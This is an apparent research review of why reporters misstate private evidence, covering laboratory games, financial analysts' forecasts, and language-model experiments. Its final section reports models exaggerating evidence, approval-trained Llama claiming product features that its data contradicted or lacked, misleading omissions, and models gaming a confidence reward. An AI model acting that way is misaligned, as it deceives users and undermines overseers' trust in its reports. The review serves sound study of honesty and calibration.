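One explanation for why partisan reporters reveal so much is that people start from the literal truth and think only a few steps beyond it, for example by adding the bias to the true number. Cai and Wang found clear signs of this reasoning. When the bias was 4, participants who sent the message "5" had most often seen the number 1, and those who sent "7" had most often seen 3. About three-quarters of participants fitted one of the types that this explanation predicts.

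The other explanation is that people find lying unpleasant. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an eye-tracking experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which reporters' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. This could reflect guilt or just the mental effort of deceiving someone. In another experiment they review, Wood estimated that both explanations contributed, but that limited reasoning contributed more.

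Honesty that comes from a dislike of lying would carry over to a trained model only if the model had already learned something similar from human writing. Honesty that comes from limited reasoning might disappear with enough practice, since an algorithm can find a lie that raises its reward by trial and error, without reasoning about the listener. Experiments with people are too short to show whether it would. One pattern of excess honesty that Blume, Lai and Lim review was still stable after 40 rounds, but a training run can involve many thousands.

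### Noisier evidence

Cox and Stoddard varied the accuracy of private evidence directly. They put students at Virginia Commonwealth University into groups of three, which stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every member had one token to keep or put into a group fund. Each token in the fund paid every member 1.1 tokens if the return was high and nothing if it was low, and the two returns were equally likely. Members saw private signals about the return, told each other "high" or "low", and then decided whether to contribute. A member with a low signal had a reason to say "high", because this might persuade the others to contribute.

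When the signals were right 80% of the time, members reported a low signal truthfully in 89% of cases despite the temptation to misreport, and 78% of members never sent a false message. When Cox and Stoddard cut the accuracy to 70%, members with low signals misreported significantly more often.

The noisier signals made lying more profitable. Suppose the other two members are truthful and each contributes if at least two of the three pieces of information are favorable. A false "high" then helps the liar only if the return really is high and the other two have received opposite signals, so that the lie tips the balance. With an accuracy of 80%, the expected gain is

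0.2 × (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) × 2 × 1.1 ≈ 0.14 tokens

The first factor is the chance that the return is high despite the low signal, and the bracket is the chance that the others' signals disagree. The last two factors are the two extra tokens in the fund and the amount each pays the liar. At an accuracy of 70%, the first factor rises to 0.3 and the bracket to 0.42, so the gain almost doubles to 0.28 tokens.

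Noise may also have made lies harder to detect, because members saw the return after each round but never one another's signals. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the larger gain.

Cai and Wang found no such effect when they added noise to their game. In one session, reporters saw the true number with 90% probability and a random draw otherwise. The correlation between what reporters saw and what they said was 0.35 at a bias of 4, close to the 0.39 without noise. This is weak evidence that noise has no effect, because the random draw was correct one time in five, so reporters still saw the right number 92% of the time. Cai and Wang also changed the payoffs and the permitted messages in the same session, and their reporters gained nothing extra from the noise, unlike the members of Cox and Stoddard's groups.

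Cox and Stoddard made the return more predictable in another version of their game. Each token in the fund paid each member 0.8 or 0.3 instead of 1.1 or 0, which left the average at 0.55. Members with low signals again misreported more often than in the original game. Because the fund paid something even in the bad case, a member always gained from the others' contributions, and the expected gain from a lie rose to 0.26 tokens. The result agrees with the partisan theory, in which a narrower spread of outcomes makes a conflict of interest more damaging.

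### When lies may come to light

Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2017) varied the chance of exposure while keeping the penalty the same. In their game, the listener could impose a severe punishment at no cost to himself if he learned how the reporter had behaved. He always learned this in one version and had a 50% chance of learning it in the other. The threat of punishment deterred deception about equally well in both.

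Checks may still matter a lot despite this result. If the penalty is much larger than the gain from lying, lying remains unprofitable even when the chance of exposure is halved, so the theory also predicts little change. The result suggests that random checks can replace universal ones when penalties are severe, but we can't infer from it what would happen if only one report in a hundred were exposed. Exposure in this game also revealed what the reporter had done, whereas a developer may see only the outcome.

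Detection without a penalty could even increase lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Ederer and Min (2022) analyze a theoretical model in which a reporter chooses a reporting policy in advance and a listener sometimes detects lies. As detection becomes more likely, the reporter lies more often to make up for the lies that fail. Neither side's average payoff changes until the probability of detection passes a threshold, above which the listener gains and the reporter loses.

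People can also punish suspected liars without a formal penalty. In Cox and Stoddard's original game, members became suspicious of anyone who said "high", was not contradicted by both of the others, and then kept the token. When two of the three pieces of information were favorable, members who had seen this behavior in their group had about three-quarters lower odds of contributing. A liar could therefore lose future contributions even though nobody saw the false signal.

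### How the senses of predictability compare

In these experiments, the direction of predictability's effect on misreporting depends on what "predictable" means. The table lists each change the experimenters made and what happened to misreporting.

| What changed | Effect on predictability | Effect on misreporting | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate rose from 60% to 80% | More predictable (skewed base rate) | Rose | Meloso and colleagues |
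| Possible returns moved closer together | More predictable (narrower spread) | Rose | Cox and Stoddard |
| Signals became less accurate, from 80% to 70% | Less predictable (more outcome noise) | Rose | Cox and Stoddard |
| Signals became slightly noisy | Less predictable (more outcome noise) | No visible change | Cai and Wang |
| Chance of exposure fell from 100% to 50%, with severe penalties | Less checkable | Little change | Behnk and colleagues |

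In all three cases where misreporting rose, the experimenter's change had also made a false report more profitable relative to the truth. People may therefore be responding to the gain, and predictability may matter only because it changes the gain. The sessions with the trusting program support this view, since truthfulness rose by 17 points in them while the base rate stayed the same.

The crystal-ball data cannot rule out that the base rate affects honesty separately from the reward. In every condition in the earlier table, telling the truth about an orange shell paid at least as well as misreporting it when the base rate was 60%, and paid less when it was 80%. An experimenter could separate the two effects by paying reporters a bonus of about 12 cents for each orange report at a base rate of 80%, which would make honesty as profitable as it was with human evaluators at 60%. If reporters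 still hid more orange shells at 80%, the skewed base rate would be discouraging honesty in some way other than through the reward.

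## Records of financial analysts

Financial analysts forecast company profits for a living, so their records offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Studies of data from the 1980s and early 1990s found that analysts were more optimistic about companies whose earnings were hard to predict. The usual explanation was that analysts flattered the managers they depended on for information. Later studies found either no such pattern or the reverse. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers cannot see what evidence each analyst had.

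### Why earnings forecasts make a natural test

An analyst typically forecasts a company's earnings per share for the coming quarter or year. Several analysts may cover the same company, and the company publishes its results on a schedule regardless of their forecasts. The records are large. Eames and Glover (2017), in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts’ Earnings Forecast Bias*, used 182,367 observations, each covering one company in one quarter. Some companies earn about the same every year and others swing between profit and loss, so researchers can compare forecasts of predictable and unpredictable outcomes.

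Checkability hardly varies among analysts' earnings forecasts, because companies always publish their earnings. "Unpredictable" usually means that a company's earnings or share price have been erratic, which mixes the spread of possible outcomes with outcome noise. For example, a copper mine's profits may vary widely from year to year, but an analyst who knows the copper price and the mine's output may still forecast them well.

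### The case for flattery

Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan (1998), in *Earnings Predictability and Bias in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, argued that analysts issue optimistic forecasts to get private information from managers. Under this *management-access hypothesis*, managers favor analysts who issue optimistic forecasts because those forecasts support the share price. Analysts need managers' information most when a company's past is a poor guide to its future. The managers' goodwill works like an approval reward because they give it before anyone knows the outcome.

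The three researchers studied annual forecasts for 1989 to 1993 from Value Line, an investment research firm, and averaged the bias over the five years. They measured predictability with a statistical model of past earnings and with Value Line's ranking of how stable each company's earnings had been. By both measures, forecasts were more optimistic when earnings were less predictable. Huberts and Fuller (1995), in *Predictability Bias in the U.S. Equity Market*, had found the same pattern after sorting companies by the size of analysts' past errors. Shares in the least predictable companies later performed worse, which suggests that investors had not fully allowed for the optimism.

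Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, argued that flattery can make a forecast more accurate. To illustrate, suppose an analyst adds *b* cents to her honest forecast, and each added cent buys information that lowers the variance of her error by *a*. If the variance without flattery is *v*, her expected squared error is

*b*² + *v* − *ab*

The expected squared error is lowest when *b* = *a*/2. For an erratic company with *v* = 100 (a typical error of 10 cents) and *a* = 4, the analyst should add 2 cents to her forecast, which cuts the expected squared error from 100 to 96. If flattery removes the same percentage of the variance at a steady company with *v* = 4, she should add less than a tenth of a cent. Even an analyst who is paid only for accuracy may therefore misreport, because her report affects what evidence she receives. Erratic earnings also make flattery harder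 to detect, as the earlier calculation of penalties showed, so both mechanisms should lead to more optimism about erratic companies.

Lim tested his model on brokers' quarterly forecasts from 1984 to 1996, using the median of the latest forecasts analysts issued in the 90 days before the quarter ended. He measured a company's unpredictability by how much its weekly share returns varied after he removed market-wide movements. Forecasts were more optimistic for companies with more variable returns. Eames and Glover repeated the test for the same years and found the same link, but it was small. Forecasts for a company one standard deviation less predictable than another were about half a cent more optimistic on a $50 share, which typically earned 88 cents a quarter.

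### Bad surprises that look like flattery

Researchers measure bias as the forecast minus actual earnings, so an unexpected loss makes an honest forecast look optimistic. Eames and Glover sorted company-quarters from 1984 to 1996 into 20 groups by actual earnings. Forecasts were more optimistic for larger losses and more pessimistic for larger profits. Earnings were also least predictable at both extremes. Companies with variable share returns earned less on average, so a comparison of predictable and unpredictable companies partly compares good results with bad ones.

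Eames and Glover (2003) studied Value Line's annual forecasts in *Earnings predictability and the direction of analysts' earnings forecast errors*. After controlling for the level of earnings, they found no significant association between earnings predictability and forecast error, and so no evidence of deliberate optimism.

But controlling for actual earnings can also mislead. Gu (2004) objected that actual earnings are what analysts are trying to forecast. Suppose all forecasts are honest, and analysts expect steady companies to earn $2 a share and erratic ones to earn $1. Now compare only the companies that went on to earn $1.50. The steady companies fell short of their forecasts, so those forecasts look optimistic. The erratic companies beat theirs, so those forecasts look pessimistic. The control creates a link between unpredictability and pessimism even though every forecast was honest.

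To address this objection, Eames and Glover (2017) also tried the forecast itself as a control, since analysts set it before the outcome. They also tried Value Line's ranking in place of Lim's measure, because share prices can vary for reasons that have little to do with how predictable earnings are. The table shows which kind of forecast went with less predictable earnings. "Weak" means significant only at the 10% level.

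| Measure of predictability | Control | 1984–1996 | 1997–2000 | 2001–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim's | None | Optimistic | No clear link | No clear link |
| Lim's | Forecast | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic (weak) |
| Lim's | Actual earnings | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Value Line's | None | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |

Gu's objection applies to the third row. The second row avoids it, and there Lim's result for 1984 to 1996 survives.

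The last row looks like the strongest evidence against Lim, though its choice of companies, rather than its better measure, may have reversed his result. Value Line ranked only about 1,600 companies, which cut the sample for 1984 to 1996 from 73,815 company-quarters to 16,865. When Eames and Glover applied Lim's own measure to this smaller sample, less predictable earnings also went with pessimism, so the choice of companies was enough to change the sign. Across the whole period to 2007, the gap between the most and least predictable companies in Value Line's ranking was about 4 cents on a $50 share.

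### New disclosure rules and beatable forecasts

Two changes in American law changed what analysts could gain by flattering managers. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of December 1995 made it safer for companies to publish forecasts of their own results, and many more did. From October 2000, Regulation FD barred managers from giving important information only to selected analysts.

If analysts had been flattering managers to get private information, the link between unpredictability and optimism should have weakened after Regulation FD took effect in October 2000. But by Lim's measure, the link had already disappeared in the 1997–2000 period, and Eames and Glover found no significant change afterwards. The regulation is also an imperfect test because some analysts kept their private access to managers.

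Managers' preferences may have changed as well. A manager who wants to announce a pleasant surprise does not want an optimistic forecast just before the announcement. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001) found strong support, after 1992, for the claim that analysts start the year with optimistic forecasts and then "walk down" to a figure the company can beat. Ciccone (2005), in *Trends in analyst earnings forecast properties*, found that optimism faded over time and that quarterly forecasts for profitable companies became pessimistic.

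Eames and Glover argue that analysts rely more on managers' guidance when they have little other information, so managers of companies with erratic earnings can push forecasts down more easily. On this account, unpredictability still makes analysts more dependent on managers, but the direction of the bias depends on what managers want. Ke and Yu (2006) offer some support for this version of the access hypothesis, finding that analysts who moved from early optimism to late pessimism were more accurate, especially about companies whose earnings were hard to forecast. That would make sense if pleasing managers still earned analysts better information. But an analyst who believes a manager's low guidance and repeats it is misreporting only if she leaves out her own evidence for a higher forecast.

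### Honest forecasts that look biased

Analysts leave no record of their private evidence, whereas the crystal-ball experiment recorded the shells. Several kinds of honest behavior can also produce the same errors as flattery.

One is selective coverage. Ramnath, Rock and Shane (2008), in *The financial analyst forecasting literature*, describe a study by McNichols and O'Brien which found that analysts tend to cover companies they think well of. Suppose analysts' honest estimates are spread evenly around a true figure of $2, and everyone with an estimate below $2 stops covering the company. If the estimates ranged 10 cents either way, the average of those that remain is 5 cents too high. If they ranged 60 cents either way, it is 30 cents too high. Optimism then rises with unpredictability even though every published forecast is honest. (An analyst who drops a company to avoid publishing bad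 news is still withholding evidence.)

Lopsided outcomes have a similar effect. Suppose a company earns $2 a share nine years in ten and loses $3 in the tenth. It earns $1.50 on average, but an analyst who wants to minimize the average size of her errors should forecast $2 every year. Her forecasts will be 50 cents too high on average. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* (2012) discusses this explanation of analysts' optimism.

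*Biased forecasts or biased earnings?* (Abarbanell and Lehavy, 2003) shows how much a few large errors can affect the average forecast error. In 33,548 quarterly forecasts from 1985 to 1998, the average error was optimistic by 0.126% of the share price, but the median error was zero, and earnings beat the forecast 48% of the time and fell short 40% of the time. The largest shortfalls tended to come with unusually negative accruals, the accounting adjustments that separate reported profit from cash. Managers have some choice about when to record a loss, so they can make an accurate forecast look optimistic after the fact. The analyst's evaluators then compare her forecast with earnings that managers, who have a stake in the figure, helped to determine.

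Analysts may also still be learning how a company behaves. In *Predictability in Financial Analyst Forecast Errors*, Markov and Tamayo (2003) used simulations to show that rational learning can explain why an analyst's errors in one quarter help predict those in the next.

### Estimating the weight on unseen evidence

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found a way to estimate how analysts use private evidence without seeing it. Let *c* be the *consensus*, an average of the forecasts already published, and let *y* be the figure that the analyst's private evidence points to. Her forecast is

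*f* = *ky* + (1 − *k*)*c*

where *k* is the weight she gives her evidence. If *h* is the weight the evidence deserves, her expected error is

(*k* − *h*)/*k* × (*f* − *c*)

Suppose the consensus forecast is $2, an analyst's own evidence points to $3, and the two are equally reliable. Her best estimate is $2.50. If she forecasts $2.75, she will be 25 cents too high on average, which is a third of the gap between her forecast and the consensus. If she forecasts $2.25, she will be 25 cents too low on average. If an analyst exaggerates her evidence, her forecasts therefore tend to be too high when they are above the consensus and too low when they are below it. If she shades her forecasts towards the consensus, the pattern is reversed. An honest analyst's errors show neither pattern.

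In about 1.37 million forecasts from 1985 to 2001, analysts gave their private evidence too much weight on average. They exaggerated it more when their forecasts were more favorable than the consensus. When their forecasts were less favorable, they sometimes gave it too little weight. The basic theory of reputation predicts instead that analysts will generally give their evidence too little weight. The forecasts fit better with the theories of contests and of reporters who know their own ability, combined with some reluctance to report bad news.

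An overconfident analyst would also give her evidence too much weight, without meaning to mislead anyone. Chen and Jiang tried to separate the two explanations by looking at what analysts stood to gain. Analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded shares, which bring in more commission. They favored good news more if their employer later did investment banking work for the company, and they distorted less just before an earnings announcement, when a mistake is easier to remember. Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives matter more than errors of judgement. Ramnath and colleagues describe an experiment with 60 professional analysts that also suggests incentives matter. Those in the role of an underwriter's analyst gave the most optimistic forecasts, and a control group gave the least optimistic.

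More recently, Taipliadis (2025) separated analysts' responses to private and public signals in forecasts of company revenue. He also found that they give too much weight to private signals and too little to public ones, but he attributes this exaggeration to a behavioral bias.

van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2020), in *Man vs. Machine Learning*, avoid the problem of bad surprises by comparing analysts with a machine-learning forecast made before the outcome. Analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so for earnings further in the future. A benchmark of this kind cannot include an analyst's private evidence, however, so a gap in any single case may reflect what she knows.

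Researchers could measure how predictability affects misreporting by estimating *k*/*h* separately for steady and erratic companies. This ratio would be a more direct measure than average optimism because it compares the weight analysts give their evidence with the weight it deserves.

### Following the crowd

Reputation theory predicts that analysts will hide private evidence when strong public information contradicts it. Such public information is the nearest equivalent here to a skewed base rate. In *Herding among Investment Newsletters*, Graham (1999) derived this prediction and several others, and tested his model on newsletters that could copy Value Line's recommendations. His main results support the other predictions. Newsletter writers were more likely to follow Value Line if they had a high reputation to protect or low ability. The result for ability fits the theory that reporters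 with weak evidence have more reason to hide it.

Many studies measure herding by how close a forecast is to the consensus, but Chen and Jiang show that this distance depends on an analyst's ability as well as strategy. An able analyst who gives a weight of 60% to evidence that deserves 80% is herding, while a weak analyst who gives 28% to evidence that deserves 20% is exaggerating. The able analyst's forecast will typically still be further from the consensus, so the usual measure would wrongly rate the weak analyst as herding more.

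Forecasts can also converge because analysts learn from each other. *The Effects of Firms' Information Environment on Analysts' Herding Behavior (Digest Summary)* (Joshi, 2017) describes a study in which analysts moved towards the consensus when a company disclosed little and better-informed colleagues had published early forecasts. An analyst who knows little about such a company may honestly conclude that a better-informed colleague is right.

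The best evidence on public information comes from a field experiment on Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts from the public. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* first tracked what users looked at before forecasting. The more public information they viewed, the less weight they gave their private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all forecasts became less accurate.

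Both effects can occur without dishonesty. Suppose the public estimate is $2, and 100 users have independent private evidence that averages $3. If each user's evidence is as reliable as the public estimate, each user's best forecast weights the two equally, and the forecasts average $2.50. That average counts the public estimate 100 times, once in each forecast. But the users' combined evidence is far more reliable than the single public estimate, so the best combined forecast is close to $3.

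Users who look up more information may differ from those who look up less, so the researchers also restricted what randomly chosen users could see about randomly chosen stocks. The average forecast was again more accurate when users could not see the public information, and Estimize changed its website to hide that information from forecasters.

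## Experiments with language models

Language models misreport their evidence when a reward favors misreporting, and a better reward can make their stated confidence much more accurate. The experiments showing this varied the model's interests, its reward or how much it could see. None varied the base rate or outcome noise and then counted misreports, so they test the theories about predictability only indirectly.

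### Models in the Crawford and Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the reporter's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. In each of 39,569 calls, a model received a number between 0 and 1, its bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message to a listener. Four of the models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The four non-reasoning models include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

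In the most informative equilibrium, a model with a bias of 0.04 that sees 0.40 reports only that the number lies between 0.18 and 0.51. The language models instead reported an exact figure, typically the true number plus the bias, which would be 0.44 here. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias.

The table shows how much the messages revealed alongside the theory's predictions. A score of 1 means the message fully reveals the number, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the message format in 16% of its calls.

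| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information predicted | Information revealed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

Adding the bias is a misreport because it overstates the evidence, but a listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number. The listener in this experiment was a statistical program fitted to the logged messages, so it had learned to make that correction. Exaggerating therefore left a model better off than the vague equilibrium reports would have. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do where vague reports are more advantageous.

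Adding the bias is the best strategy against a listener who takes every figure literally, and many of Cai and Wang's human participants reasoned the same way. The models revealed about as much information when the prompt told them to maximize their payoff as when it stressed honesty.

The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium reports when a hint gave them the number of intervals. With the hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The other four models almost never did. Following the hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

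A model could pass this test by recalling a textbook formula, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave models a false hint, a number of intervals two higher than the game allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and named the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false hint, so it is unclear whether it had worked out the intervals after the correct hint or just fitted some to the number given.

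This experiment provides little evidence about predictability, because it varied only the conflict of interest. Every number was equally likely, and the model always saw it exactly. In equilibrium, a larger bias has the same effect on the number of intervals as a narrower spread of outcomes, but this equivalence can't be used to predict how models behave when they don't play the equilibrium. For example, a model that always reports the true number plus its bias would do the same if the numbers had a narrower spread.

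### Agents that learn inside the game

Unlike those eight models, the much simpler agents in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) were trained on their payoffs in the game. The reporter sees one of six evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message for each number. The listener does the same for each possible response to each message. Both mostly choose the option with the highest estimated payoff, and they experiment less over time.

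After several hundred thousand rounds, the two agents usually settled into an equilibrium, and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. For biases below 0.1, full revelation is an equilibrium, but the agents reached it only when the bias was almost zero. Training inside the game therefore removed the excess candor that both people and language models show. This supports the suspicion that honesty from limited reasoning can disappear with enough practice.

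However, the agents start without a language. A message means nothing until the listener learns to respond to it, so the reporter can withhold evidence but cannot state a falsehood. Language models start with words the listener already understands, and earlier training may also have made them inclined to be honest.

Condorelli and Furlan also tried skewed base rates. In one version the highest number was six times as likely as the lowest, and in another the probabilities were reversed. In both, communication stayed roughly in line with the most informative equilibrium. When low numbers were common, the listener sometimes did worse than if it had ignored every message, while the reporter did better. They have no convincing explanation for this, but suspect that ties between the listener's best responses play a part. The skew was mild, reducing the variance of the numbers by only about a quarter,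 and they compared the results for each distribution with the theory for that distribution, rather than comparing skewed distributions with even ones.

The result also depends on how quickly the listener adapts. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied a similar learning reporter whose listener always knows its current strategy and responds optimally. A biased reporter never settles on one strategy. In simulations, it sent the same message for all numbers above some threshold. Below the threshold, it kept trying to pass each number off as the next one up, and the listener kept correcting for this. The changing messages were so informative that both sides did better than in any equilibrium.

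Unlike either listener, a fixed grading program in reinforcement learning never adapts. If it scores exaggerated reports as if they were accurate, nothing in the training discourages the exaggeration.

### Training on approval

Approval rewards create this problem when the evaluator cannot see the model's evidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Machine Bullshit* with an assistant that helps shoppers choose between three products. The shopper sees only the prices and asks about a feature, such as 5G support on a phone. The assistant has a table of product data, which may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it lacks the feature, or leave the entry blank.

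The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which ratings of the answers determine the reward. Here the reward depended on the user's immediate satisfaction, before they could be disappointed by a purchase. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

| Product data | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points | Times as often | Odds ratio |
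|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 10.3 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 56.1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| Entry blank | 20.9% | 84.5% | 63.6 | 4.0 | 21 |

After training, claims that contradicted the data rose from about one in eight to two in three. When the entry was blank, the model answered that it didn't know in 62% of cases before training and in 10% afterwards.

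Liang and colleagues conclude that training increases deception more when the truth is unknown than when it is known to be unfavorable. They compared odds ratios, which divide the odds of a positive claim after training by the odds before. When the truth was unknown because the entry was blank, the probability of a positive claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, which raised the odds from 0.26 to 5.5, a factor of about 21. When the feature was known to be absent, the odds rose from 0.13 to 2.1, a factor of about 16.

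A statistical test shows that chance alone would rarely produce this difference, but it is small compared with the effect of training in both cases. Its direction depends on the measure. Positive claims became 5.8 times as common when the feature was absent and 4.0 times as common when the entry was blank, because they were rarer before training when the feature was absent.

An "unknown" or blank entry means that the model lacks evidence that somebody else could easily look up, not that the feature is unpredictable. The feature might be nearly universal or very rare, and the experiment did not vary this. There is also no outcome noise in whether a phone on sale supports 5G. A positive claim about a blank entry invents evidence, though the claim may be true, whereas a positive claim about an absent feature conceals contrary evidence.

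The theory fits these results better if we consider whether the shopper can check the model's claims. If the shopper rewards good news and cannot check it, the model gets the most reward by claiming that every product has the feature. Llama-3-8b moved most of the way to this policy, but its rate of positive claims still ranged from 68% to 98% depending on the data.

Training seems to have weakened the model's tendency to report the truth rather than its ability to recognize it. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, then scored how far its claims departed from those beliefs, from 0 (claims follow beliefs closely) to 1 (no relation). Training raised the score by 0.29. The method assumes that these probabilities reflect what the model believes, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

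Some of the misreports were true statements that misled by omission, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, they became more common, and their average harm to the shopper's outcome rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. A grader that only checked whether each sentence was true would miss these statements.

Both trained models are small, and the newer one dates from 2024. Larger models from that year also made more unsupported claims when a prompt gave them a conflict of interest. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve an institution as well as the user, such claims became about 26 percentage points more common. The reasoning models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game are far more recent and also overstated their evidence when given a bias. But their overstatement was easy to undo, and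 they weren't trained on approval in the game. Their behavior therefore doesn't show whether approval training would still produce false claims on the scale seen in Llama-3-8b.

### Training models to state their confidence

Rewards for accurate confidence, such as RLCR, have the opposite aim. The next table shows two experiments with them. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are right. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions about short texts, then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including mathematics and science. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a newer eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then tested it on mathematics and other kinds of question.

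| Experiment | Training reward | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Damani and colleagues | Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee | None | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 |
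| Lee and Lee | Accuracy only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

Training with an accuracy reward made the models' confidence on new tasks less reliable than it was before that training. Training with RLCR instead resulted in less than half the calibration error on those tasks. Some of the habit of reporting confidence accurately therefore carries over to new tasks, but the remaining error of 0.2 is still large. A model with that error might be right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

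The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than from prompting the model to think more carefully. When Damani and colleagues prompted the accuracy-trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on familiar tasks fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's calibration error was only 0.09 even when they prompted it to skip the analysis.

A model can be well calibrated without reporting its evidence. If a model is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. RLCR's penalty on familiar tasks was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the accuracy-trained model, so most of the improvement could have come from the model learning how often it is right overall.

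Another measure shows that RLCR's confidence does carry some evidence about individual answers. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer, the RLCR model assigns higher confidence to the right one 69% of the time. The accuracy-trained model does so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Damani and colleagues came close to varying outcome noise in their training set. Each question needs two paragraphs of evidence, and they removed one paragraph from a third of the examples and both from another third. A model that reported its evidence well would be confident when it had both paragraphs and doubtful when it had none. But their main results average over the three conditions, so they don't show whether the model's confidence was more faithful when the evidence was complete.

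#### Later versions of the reward

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, also asks the model for its confidence *d* that its reasoning is sound. It subtracts two penalties from the RLCR reward, one for right answers that grows with the squared gap between *d* and the answer confidence *c*, and one for wrong answers that grows with *d*². RL-ARC had the lowest calibration error on new tasks in the table.

However, the new penalties mean that the model no longer does best by stating its true confidence. Suppose both have a weight of 1 and an answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected penalty is lowest when *d* = *pc*, and substituting this into the reward shows that the best confidence to state is

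*c* = *p*/(1 + *p*(1 − *p*))

A model that believes it has a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting 58%, and one that believes it has a 95% chance does so by reporting 91%. The reward alone therefore creates a weaker incentive to understate confidence when the answer is nearly certain. RL-ARC may still improve calibration in practice, because models tend to be overconfident on new tasks and lowering their reported confidence offsets that error.

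Training for calibration can also reduce accuracy by more than the table suggests. When Lee and Lee used a Llama model with eight billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% with the accuracy reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. One way to reduce this conflict between accuracy and calibration is to apply one training signal to the words of the reasoning and another to the words that state the confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a method called DCPO that does this.

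Tan and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary question sets sometimes learned to give wrong answers with low confidence to selected questions when a badly designed confidence reward made this worthwhile. Rewards that met their conditions for preventing this behavior were resistant to it.

Asking for several answers can reveal more of the evidence, but the first answer may be less likely to be acceptable. Puri and colleagues tested this on descriptions of patients for whom several diagnoses were plausible. A model trained to list three diagnoses with a confidence for each produced an average of 0.77 acceptable diagnoses per patient. Three separate attempts by a model trained to give a single diagnosis produced 0.65. But the first diagnosis on the list was acceptable 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

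### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events add outcome noise that reasoning cannot remove. But the outcomes eventually become known, so a developer can score a model's stated probabilities without paying for labels. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, using the Brier score as the reward. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later trained one with 32 billion parameters. That model's Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

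Forecasting experiments also show why a developer might not want to reward the Brier score alone. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared three rewards on questions with many possible answers. Rewarding accuracy alone led to very poor confidence estimates. Rewarding the Brier score alone improved both the confidence estimates and accuracy, but gave the model little incentive to look for the right answer to a hard question. Adding the two rewards, as RLCR does, gave the best results.

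Under the Brier score alone, answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores better than an honest guess that will probably be wrong. Adding a reward for accuracy removes this advantage. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and otherwise guessed with low confidence. Unlike "Unknown", these guesses show which answer the model's weak evidence favors.

A model can also learn to gather its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model searched the web before forecasting, but could see only pages published before a cutoff date. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40%, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

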